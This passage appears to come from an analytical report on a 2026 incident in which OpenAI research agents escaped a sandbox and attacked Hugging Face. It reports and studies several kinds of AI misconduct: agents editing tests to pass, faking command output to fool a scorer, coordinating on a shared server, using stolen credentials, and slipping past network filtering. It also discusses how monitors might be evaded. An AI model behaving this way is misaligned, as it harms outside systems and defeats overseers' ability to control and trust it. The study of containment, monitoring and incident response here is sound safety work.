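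The next thing to check is the training data. Developers often train a new model on examples written by an older one, a practice called distillation. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how this can pass on cheating. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve number puzzles by editing a small program, and kept only the answers that passed the tests. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally changed the test instead. These answers passed too, so the filter kept them, and they made up about 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 examples.

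When the researchers trained smaller models directly with reinforcement learning, only two of eight learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not, but when it was first trained on the o4-mini examples, the same kind of reinforcement learning led it to cheat on 96 per cent of the puzzles in a final test. Cheating learned on the puzzles also carried over to ordinary coding problems. The effect varied between models, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after training on the contaminated examples.

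A successful break-in can enter a dataset in the same way, because its score makes it look like a good solution. Anyone who reuses examples from an affected run has to check how the agent got its answers as well as whether they were correct. METR did not examine whether the internal research model would have produced training data for other OpenAI models. OpenAI has since said it will strengthen its filters for synthetic data and test the alignment of models it uses to train other models.

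The tasks and graders also need repair, preferably before training resumes. Otherwise even a clean checkpoint will be given the same impossible tasks and may learn the same behaviour again. Researchers have to do much of this work, because a security engineer can close a route through a server but will not usually know that a spreadsheet task depends on a missing file. Security staff still have to remove what agents leave behind on the machines, such as the key material that let a different OpenAI model regain administrator access on 19 July. That model could use the keys regardless of what it had learned in its own training.

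### Rewarding an agent for stopping

OpenAI says a model facing a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop safely. It is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent worked as well as whether it finished, and that reward the agent for correctly identifying a broken task.

In the earlier example, suppose one of the 64 agents reports that the task is impossible and the grader gives it a score of 1. If the other agents all score 0, including the one that broke out, the honest report gets the advantage of +7.9. But if the grader also gives the break-in a 1, each of the two agents gets about +5.6, and training encourages both behaviors. Rewarding honesty is therefore not enough unless the developer can also detect the break-in and withhold its reward.

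Developers can put a similar rule in the agent's instructions. The model specification in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tells agents to "report impossibility instead of gaming it". If the tests contradict each other or the task specification, the agent should follow the task specification and report the conflict. Instructions alone may not be enough, since *BAITBENCH* found that prompts emphasising valid solutions did not reliably reduce cheating.

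A grader that rewards stopping also needs a way to determine when stopping is right. Even ExploitGym's developers can only estimate how many of their tasks are impossible. If the grader accepts every claim of impossibility, giving up becomes an easy form of reward hacking, and the developer ends up with a model that abandons difficult work. The developer could instead mix solvable tasks with tasks deliberately made impossible, as *ImpossibleBench* does for testing, so that the right answer is known in each case. Agents might still learn to recognise the artificial tasks without becoming more honest about real ones.

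Graders that judge conduct can also have loopholes. *RUBAS* (2026) describes a system that scores agents against a written list of safety criteria. The system subtracts 0.6 points when the reasoning in the final response is empty, because a model might otherwise meet the criteria by leaving out its reasoning. A model could presumably still write reasoning that satisfies the grader without changing what it does.

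Even an imperfect reward for stopping could help researchers find faulty tasks sooner. The agent that posted the first request on OpenAI's package server in May was missing a file it needed. If it had stopped and reported this, and somebody had read the report, the researchers could have supplied the file or withdrawn the task.

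## Containment failure or misaligned model

A tighter sandbox, a better-behaved model or a test without impossible tasks might each have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face in July 2026. Most commentators argued that the lack of one of these was the real cause. Which explanation a company accepts matters in practice, because different teams close holes in servers and retrain models.

### The case against the sandbox

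Soon after OpenAI's first statement on 21 July, several security specialists described the intrusion as an engineering failure. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits told TechCrunch it was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", a remark quoted in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The article also quotes an email to Forbes from Jake Williams of IANS Research. Williams strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab, based on the little that OpenAI had published by then, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data if that was the cause. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that a test like this should be run on machines with no internet connection.

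Their view amounts to roughly this argument:

1. A capable agent with a hacking task will use any opening it can reach.
2. OpenAI had every reason to expect this. It ran the test to measure hacking skill, and it had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products.
3. Whoever runs a dangerous test is responsible for keeping it contained.
4. The fault therefore lies with the people who built and ran the sandbox.

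Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, told Gold that models will pursue their goal by any available means unless developers have explicitly trained them not to. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that nobody can list everything a model might try, so companies should use limits outside the model to control what it can do. But if training could have taught the agents to stop, as Cappos suggests, the people who trained the model share the responsibility.

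If OpenAI had given the same agents the same tasks on machines with no path to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. This is the most certain counterfactual in the dispute, and it strongly supports the claim that weak containment was a necessary cause of the harm. The agents would probably still have misbehaved on those machines, because they needed only a shared server to set up their message board and would have had the same reasons to try to fool the test's scorer.

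The claim that a hacking task leads an agent to use any opening is weaker. The agent that began probing the package server in May had a spreadsheet task, so agents could start looking for a way out without a hacking task. Other agents had a hacking task and an opening but declined to use the opening.

Klonick writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". OpenAI later reported that the agents had used flaws nobody knew about, and missing those is more excusable than getting a setting wrong. Her criticism fits the restart on 7 July better, because by then OpenAI staff had seen agents misuse the same server in several ways.

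### The case against the model

Those who blame the model rely mainly on what the agents wrote while they worked. Their argument runs:

1. The agents understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.
2. They could have stopped, but most of them went on.
3. Developers will never close every opening, so a model that knowingly oversteps will sooner or later find another.
4. Repairing the sandbox therefore leaves the more important fault in place.

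METR and Redwood Research found good evidence that the agents understood their actions were unintended. The instructions limited each agent to one vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another method. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators often found agents acknowledging that their own or other agents' actions were unintended. They found no agent that thought the attack on Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The sample was small, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading, may have made errors that METR did not catch. METR was also concerned that GPT-5.6 Sol described other agents too charitably, in which case their behavior would be worse than it reported.

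The agents also tried to conceal their method, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought it was acceptable. They expected the scorer to check their method, so they looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the output of a command, always in what looked like a small trial. However, the agents were nearly always trying to deceive an automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people, and OpenAI also found little evidence of this.

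Most agents that knew about the attack joined it. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly took part. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without permission. According to OpenAI, a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation.

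It is less clear what kind of fault this was. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took some comfort that the system was following instructions and trying to cheat on a test, without any high-level goals of its own. *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction by the security firm Hacktron, calls the intrusion a serious alignment failure. It repeats a reply from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compares the excuse to that of someone who robs banks after being told to make money and cannot see why people are upset.

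The transcripts that METR read later support parts of both positions. Investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, which fits Marcus's description of cheating on a test. But it also labeled 66 of the 100 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Agents had started to pick up goals from one another, which Marcus could not have known in July. None of this suggests that the models wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

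If the sandbox had been just as leaky but the model had reliably stayed within its task, Hugging Face would also have been safe. This counterfactual is less certain than the one about sealed machines, because nobody has yet built a model that reliably stays within its task. But it does show that the model's behaviour was a necessary cause as well.

Mowshowitz blames both the model and the people who were supposed to contain it. He describes "a total lack of oversight" at OpenAI in his post *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* and says that the company cannot build a sandbox that will hold its new model.

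### The agents that declined

METR found one agent that stayed out of the attack to avoid what it called malicious activity. It had worked out that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes an agent that saw its peers gaining control of Hugging Face's machines and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." It also quotes one that recognised the activity as infrastructure hacking and concluded that it should not take part. OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

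More agents refused one step and carried on with the rest. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left them running because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen credentials. Another found email credentials on the hijacked Modal application and asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A peer vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, or manipulating people to gain access. According to METR, that peer had the same name as the agent that worked out how to attack Hugging Face with a malicious dataset.

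These refusals are strong evidence that capable agents with a hacking task don't always use an available opening, because agents in the same test, with access to the same message board, made different choices. The refusals are much weaker evidence that a developer could have relied on the models' judgement. Neither OpenAI nor METR gives a total for the refusals or identifies which model each refusing agent ran on. Fewer than 54 of METR's 533 agents failed to join quickly, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

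A few more refusals would not have protected Hugging Face. One agent found the credentials and developed the malicious dataset, and another was the first to run a command on Hugging Face's servers. If nine in ten of the 533 agents had refused, more than 50 would still have been available. Refusing agents could have protected Hugging Face better by telling someone, but METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone. Some thought it was not their job, others saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was no user to notify.

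### The case against the test

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew that the incident came from OpenAI "being maybe a little sloppy with their evals". He was talking about evaluations in general, so the remark could cover the sandbox as well as the tasks.

The more specific complaint is that OpenAI gave agents tasks with no honest solution, let some of them work for days, and ran tens of thousands at once with a shared server. METR agrees that the test contributed. Because the tasks involved existing software, agents looking for a way to cheat often thought of downloading other versions of it, which led them to the package server. OpenAI asked METR to consider the question, and a company may prefer to hear that a test built by outsiders was partly responsible, but this is no reason to doubt METR's answer.

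If every task had been solvable, the message board would probably have been much quieter, since nearly all the tasks discussed there were ones no OpenAI model had solved. This is strong evidence that the tasks mattered, but an impossible task alone did not usually lead an agent to intrude. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, yet only about 1,200 agents used the board at all. Many of the others probably ran out of budget before they found it, so they may not have chosen to behave any better.

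Removing impossible tasks is also hard, because a test of maximum skill has to include tasks that no model has solved yet, and the developer often cannot tell which of them are impossible. Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois suggests a different fix in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*. He thinks OpenAI relied on one assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as the agent gains abilities and tools. In his view, the developer should reconsider whether to continue the task after each such change. An agent's first contact with the internet on 8 July would have been an obvious time to do this, if anyone at OpenAI had been watching for it.

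### What the production safeguards changed

OpenAI's later comparison on ExploitGym comes closest to testing the effect of a single factor. Replacing the plainer research set-up with the production instructions and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI's wording, "can drop", may describe the best result rather than the average. Its technical report attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. OpenAI has not published the rates, the number of attempts or which models it tested. It also changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result does not show which change mattered.

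Even with these gaps, an effect of this size strongly supports Guido's complaint about the safeties. The test required turning the hacking filters off, but it could have included an instruction to stay within bounds. Such an instruction might also make a model attack its legitimate target less aggressively and lower its score, and OpenAI has not reported whether it did.

The result also supports the case against the model, though less strongly. An instruction changes what the agent chooses to do, not what it can access, so the improvement shows that the agent's choices mattered. It also shows that the models did not have a fixed tendency to break into things. They were fairly good at staying in bounds when clearly told to, but unreliable when they had to infer the limits from the task. METR understands that nobody had deliberately made the internal research model misbehave, either by training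 away its refusals or by building it to demonstrate bad behaviour.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the attack rate might not have been enough for a run of this size. Suppose one agent in 100 attacks outside systems under the plain instructions, or about 200 of 20,000 agents. The production set-up would cut that to about two, and if the agents acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would still be 86 per cent. These agents did not act independently, because one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the message board. A developer running this many agents therefore needs containment even if the model is much better behaved.

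OpenAI also replayed some of the July attempts through auto-review, the second model that checks risky actions in its products. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt tested. This favours the containment view, since the check does not depend on the first model being aligned. But the agents in the replay could not react to the reviewer. In a live test, they might have looked for a way around it, as they did with other obstacles.

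### OpenAI's account as publicity

Klonick mainly criticises how OpenAI told the story. She writes that its July statement described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out of containment, and that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". In her account, even the remedy brought in business, because OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for defence. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick borrows the term criti-hype from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that helps to sell an industry's products by accepting its grandest claims about them.

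She worries that lawmakers who accept the story of an overpowering machine will legislate for an emergency off switch and neglect audits, incident reports and rules for testing labs, but she does not claim that OpenAI staged the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security practitioners, also warns that disclosures like this double as marketing for a model's abilities. Mowshowitz rejects the stronger claim that the attack was a marketing pitch, in a heading that calls people who believe it morons. Hacktron also doubts it, because the public might never have heard of the attack if Hugging Face had not detected it first.

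Even if OpenAI's account was self-serving, the ability it described was real. METR read the transcripts and confirmed that the agents had worked together on a long and difficult attack. The August reports were also poor advertising, because in them OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen warning signs and let the work continue. Klonick wrote a month earlier and could not take this into account.

Her warning about emphasis has held up better. OpenAI's August report has a long section on what the models did and why, but it includes little about why staff made their decisions, and METR did not investigate that either. As a result, the public knows far more about the agents' reasoning than about the reasoning of the people who approved the restart, which makes it easier to blame the model. This moderately supports Klonick's view of the account, but it is little evidence of what caused the intrusion.

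### Why there is no single cause

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the fire the oxygen caused. An investigator normally names the spark as the cause, because oxygen is always in the air. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, the same investigator would name the leak that let it in. The physics is the same in both places, but people consider oxygen normal in only one of them.

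Security engineers expect someone to probe every part of a system, so they consider an agent that probes the network normal and see the flaw in the server as the cause of the failure. Alignment researchers expect software to have flaws, so they see the cause as a model that exploits one after recognising that it shouldn't. Each group blames the part it considers abnormal, which also tends to be the part its members know how to fix. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment all at once, and the counterfactuals support that broader diagnosis.

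OpenAI describes the intrusion as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These events were linked. The impossible tasks kept persistent agents searching, the search led them to the server, and they found each other through the server. The combination would be rare if the three events were independent, since events that each happen one time in ten would all coincide only once in a thousand times. Because they were linked, another developer with hard tasks, persistent agents and a shared service should expect a similar combination far more often than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest.

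### Where the money and the blame go

Budgets make it hard to treat all the causes equally. If an internal review names the sandbox as the cause, the infrastructure team takes the blame and probably gets the money for new isolation. If it names the model, researchers have to explain their rewards and may lose months of training. If it names the test, some of the blame may shift to the researchers behind ExploitGym, who do not work for OpenAI. OpenAI avoided choosing one cause. Its plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff worked on these.

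Supporters of either view can agree on much of that plan. They still have reason to disagree about some decisions.

| Situation | If the sandbox was the main fault | If the model was the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| The network blocks an agent that is trying to get out | The control worked, so the run can continue | The attempt is a warning, so researchers should examine the model |
| Engineers have closed the hole | Restart with the same model | Keep the model out of use until its behaviour changes |
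| A test contains impossible tasks | Acceptable if the walls hold | Useful only if the grader rewards the agent for stopping |
| The model is ready for customers | Restrict its tools and permissions | Delay release until it respects limits without reminders |

In daily work, the difference between a containment failure and a misaligned model matters most when an agent's attempt to get out is blocked. OpenAI's network controls stopped one such attempt on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face. This was a success for containment but a clear sign of trouble with the model's alignment, and the agent did get out by another route. Alignment is the better standard here. Investigating blocked attempts takes little work when they are rare, and if they are too common to investigate, their frequency is itself a finding about the model.

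The containment view is harder to apply to products. A company can seal a hacking test off from the internet, but customers buy agents to work with their email, code and accounts. Safety then depends partly on the model's own restraint, although narrow permissions still reduce the damage when that restraint fails.

Researchers could narrow the dispute by rerunning the July test on a sealed copy of the network and changing one factor at a time: the instructions, the share of solvable tasks, the message board and the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The internal research model would be the obvious one to test, but OpenAI has blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

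## Who responds to an alarm and who may stop a run

Companies usually prepare for incidents by assigning a response to each category of incident, so that staff don't have to devise one while the incident is under way. In its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional safety or security categories. An alarm that fits neither may reach people who understand only part of the problem, or who are unsure whether they may stop the run.

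### Why the category matters

Suppose a monitoring tool reports that agents in separate sandboxes are leaving each other notes on a package server. A company could treat this as a security incident, a broken experiment or misconduct by the model. The table gives a plausible response for each.

| | Security incident | Broken experiment | Misconduct by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert | The security engineer on call | The researcher who launched the run, perhaps the next morning | Alignment and security staff together |
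| What they do first | Isolate the server and replace its passwords | Repair the task and discard the scores | Stop the run and check other runs of the same model |
| What makes it severe | The data or systems that someone reached | The results and computing time lost | What the agents tried to do, even if they failed |
| Who else hears of it | Lawyers and affected suppliers | The research team | Safety leaders, and anyone training on the model's output |

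OpenAI closely followed the first column when it repaired its package server in early July. The work was competent, but none of it concerned the model.

The category also affects how serious an event looks. A security team that rates incidents by damage would give a low rating to the connection that OpenAI's network controls blocked on 9 July, but an alignment researcher would probably see it as a warning.

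People outside a company may hear nothing about an event if the company decides it isn't a security incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported and was not a security incident, though the wiki's owner might have classified it differently. OpenAI then promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

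### OpenAI's revised process

To fix this, OpenAI will add a misalignment protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Certain conduct will trigger escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. OpenAI's examples are trying to get around a boundary, coordinating without permission across agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. The first two would have covered what one of its teams saw in late May. Because an attempt is enough, staff could escalate before any damage occurs.

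The protocol will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. In August OpenAI described this as work in progress and did not say which job titles would have authority over each decision.

Under a rule that OpenAI announced on 18 August, its monitoring system sends a highest-priority alert when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the people it reaches may end the experiment at once. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has a separate target of sending the alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity.

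The rule makes stopping the default, so nobody has to be confident enough to order a stop. On 27 June the on-call staff could let the hacking test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false to let it continue. Toyota's factories have long used a similar default. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, and the line stops unless a team leader clears the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station.

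Whether responders should pause a test depends on what counts as a false alarm. The June responders correctly traced the suspicious traffic to agents taking a hacking test. If a false alarm is one with no outside intruder, they had cleared it and the test could continue. But if the term means that no agent had exceeded its permissions, this alarm was real and they should have paused the test. OpenAI's new monitors check for misconduct by the model, which suggests the second definition, but OpenAI does not define the term in its announcements. Responders whose experience is with ordinary intrusions could easily apply the first.

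### Reasoning monitoring as an alarm

OpenAI monitors agents in stages because reviewing everything thoroughly would cost too much. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the agent's written reasoning and tool use. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, investigating agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to see it. OpenAI estimates that, even with this filtering, monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

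In August OpenAI estimated that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In October it reported a more detailed test, in which it replayed the recorded activity through the new safeguards. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today.

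Both results probably overstate how well the monitor would detect a new incident, because OpenAI had improved it with hindsight. The estimate also covers only whether the monitor would page someone, and on 27 June an alert had reached the right people without stopping anything.

An agent's written reasoning may also mislead the monitor. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. It helps that the monitor also reads the agent's actions.

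An incident on 20 September is better evidence, because the monitor had to detect it as it happened. A research model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was still a sandbox escape, which OpenAI had tuned the monitor to find, but the route was different from the one in July.

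The monitor raised the alert quickly. Most of the delay came afterward, because the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were then unsure whether they should stop it. Somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was in the top tier, as the planned automatic stop suggests, the run lasted about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed.

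On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job needs an identification number, which the servers running the model check before they produce any output. Once a person or a monitor cancels the number, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all research requests, so an outage interrupts everyone's work but does not leave a dangerous job running.

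Control Room fixes the mechanical part of September's delay, but it does not settle who gives the order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to intervene. A stop also can't reverse what the agent has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a concern. For example, a program that an agent has planted on someone else's machine could keep running after the model is stopped.

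If an alert takes the full 30 minutes and the responders take all of theirs, an agent has about an hour before it stops. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about that long to get a malicious package onto 15 real systems. Responders should therefore pause an agent that is already acting on the open internet before they investigate. Their half-hour is easier to justify when the agent is still inside the company's network.

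### A thousand false alarms a day

Stopping at every alarm would be simple if alarms were usually right. Suppose a company runs a million attempts a day, which is plausible given that one unit of DeepSeek's platform serves three million sandboxes. Ten of the attempts involve serious misconduct. The company's monitor catches 95 per cent of serious attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones:

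- **True alarms:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- **False alarms:** 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day

The monitor is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless attempts, but fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Harmless attempts outnumber serious ones by 100,000 to one, so the monitor raises about 100 false alarms for every serious attempt.

If every alarm paged someone, a new page would go out about every 86 seconds. Giving each one the full 30 minutes would take about 505 hours a day, enough to keep 21 people busy around the clock. They would soon learn that nearly every alarm is false and might start dismissing alarms by habit. Pausing the whole run at each alarm would be worse, because the run would hardly ever be active.

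A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower and more expensive model reads each flagged attempt, and passes on 95 per cent of the real cases but only 1 per cent of the false ones. The staff then receive about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, which take less than ten hours to review at half an hour each. But the system now misses about one serious attempt a day instead of one every two days.

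This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if both read the same reasoning. A false claim like the one that misled Anthropic's monitors in the PyPI case could then get past both. A firewall log would be a more independent check.

The best response to an alarm also depends on what a stop costs. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when

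*p* × *H* > *C*

The next table applies this to three kinds of stop, using invented costs. The last two columns show how much harm a stop would have to prevent to be worth making.

| Action | Cost of stopping | One check (*p* ≈ 0.9%) | Two checks (*p* ≈ 47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one attempt | $5 | $530 | $11 |
| Pause one run for an hour | $20,000 | $2.1 million | $42,000 |
| Halt all advanced training for 11 days | $50 million | $5.3 billion | $105 million |

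A company can therefore reasonably end a single attempt on weak evidence, but it should have much stronger evidence before it halts a whole training programme. Severity tiers apply this principle. A minor alert might end one attempt automatically and go into a daily report, while a likely breach of a critical boundary would page three teams and start the 30-minute clock. In the top tier, *H* is so large that pausing makes sense even if most alarms are false.

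Ending single attempts has a less obvious drawback during training. If an attempt gets no score because the monitor flagged its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor does not flag. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's advice that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. An alarm that routinely wipes out scores could have the same effect as a grader that sees the reasoning. Researchers could avoid this by keeping stopped attempts out of the training update, though the model would then learn nothing from them.

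Tiers can also fail if each alarm is rated separately. In the example, 1,000 harmless attempts should produce about one false alarm. The odds of getting nine by chance in a single run of 1,000 attempts are roughly one in a million, so the group should trigger a page even if each alarm looks minor. A harmless quirk in one task could explain all nine. But agents that share a server can each take a small step towards a serious result, so the people on call need to see related alarms together.

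Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for OpenAI's own monitor because, CIOL reports, the company has not published how often it uses Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. OpenAI also admits, according to IT Brief UK, that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on open-ended, real-world traffic. Staff can count false alarms by investigating each alert, but to count missed cases they would have to find the misconduct another way, for example by planting some deliberately.

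### Who should have the power to stop a run

In September the alarm reached a person within minutes, but there was confusion about who could decide to stop the run. A company could assign that decision in several ways.

| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged team | Fast, with no handover | Broad, but specialists may lose depth | One manager may answer for both the alarm and the release date |
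| Joint on-call rota | Fast if everyone knows who decides in a dispute | Research and security knowledge in the same conversation | Different interests, which can check each other |
| Security staff with a veto | Very fast to stop | Weak on what the task permitted | They get the blame for breaches but not for lost research |
| Researchers with the final say | Slow if the right researcher is asleep | Strong on the task and model, weaker on intrusions | Their own experiment is at stake |

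Researchers have the most obvious conflict of interest, because pausing a run may make them lose weeks of work and delay a model their managers want released. A researcher with the final say during an alarm would hear the same argument about speed that OpenAI's executives gave the employees who warned them about monitoring.

Security staff have a conflict of interest too, but theirs favours stopping runs. They may lose their jobs over a breach, whereas stopping a harmless run hurts somebody else's experiment. They also lack the context to recognise many false alarms, such as when a DeepSeek agent crashed a machine with an ordinary text search. With an unlimited veto, they would probably stop too many runs, and researchers might look for ways around them.

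Merging the teams would remove the handovers that failed at OpenAI between May and July. It could also remove useful disagreement, because nobody on a single team with one deadline would have the main duty of objecting. The merged team would still need both network specialists and reinforcement learning specialists, because few people know both fields well enough to cover for a specialist at night.

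A joint rota seems the best of the four options. It gets some support from the UK AI Security Institute's quick response in July, which involved both security monitoring and the evaluation team. But the institute had an easier decision than a company would, because it had no product to release. OpenAI's new procedure, which pages safety, security and research staff together, is also a joint rota.

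The confusion in September suggests that such a rota also needs a rule for disagreements. The simplest rule is that anyone on call may pause a run, and the others cannot overrule that person until they have cleared the alarm. A mistaken pause wastes some hours of computing time, which is less serious than letting an agent continue when it can get into another company's servers. The table of costs supports this rule as long as pauses are short.

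A pause can last for days or weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The previous month, it had announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. A responder who expects a pause to stop work for 11 days has a strong reason to judge the alarm false. The company can weaken that incentive by treating a brief pause and a long halt as separate decisions. The people on call would be free to pause a run and to resume it once they had cleared the alarm. Only a confirmed alarm would lead to a longer halt, and more senior people would make that decision with better evidence.

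IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes OpenAI's September guidelines, under which the senior leaders responsible for a training run should also be accountable for any incident response, and their performance reviews should take this into account. This gives them a reason to fund monitoring and respond to alerts, but it could also tempt them to classify an incident as minor, unless the reviews reward prompt reporting and penalise only poor handling. The guidelines also require an affected run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

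### Approving the next run

Restarting a run deserves more deliberation than stopping one. An emergency seldom requires a run to resume, and the attack on Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after a restart.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, recommends a written safety case before training goes ahead, modelled on those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk of an activity is acceptable. IT之家 reports that several senior people should review each one, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each of them should be able to veto the run. Raj reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent.

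These vetoes give safety staff more formal power than they had before. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group may still take part in the safety reviews that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public.

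Other developers also give their largest safety decisions to senior bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* reports that Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It also reports that Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils for approval when a model reaches an alert threshold, a sign that the model may be close to a dangerous level of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. In all three, the developers also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

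A council or board can weigh a safety case over several weeks, and it is somewhat independent of the team whose run is at stake. But it is too slow for an alarm that someone must resolve in half an hour. The company has to authorize the people on call beforehand to act on such alarms, including by stopping a run that a senior leader approved.

It is hard to establish whether an independent power to stop work prevents disasters, because a prevented disaster leaves little evidence. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* bases its argument on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets had warned against launching in cold weather, but they could only advise, and managers overruled them. The commentary proposes that four groups each have to approve a risky step and each have a "big red button" for emergencies.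 It concedes that this works only if the company is serious about it.

The Challenger case is a good argument for a veto when someone sees a danger but lacks the power to act on it. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring may have been in that position. The on-call staff on 27 June were not, since they themselves advised that the evaluation could continue.

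## Security rules for research systems and the jobs they change

Stopping a run limits damage only after an agent has begun to misbehave. Security staff can act earlier by restricting what agents can reach. OpenAI had set such limits before July 2026, but it protected its research environment less thoroughly than its products.

### Why research had weaker protection

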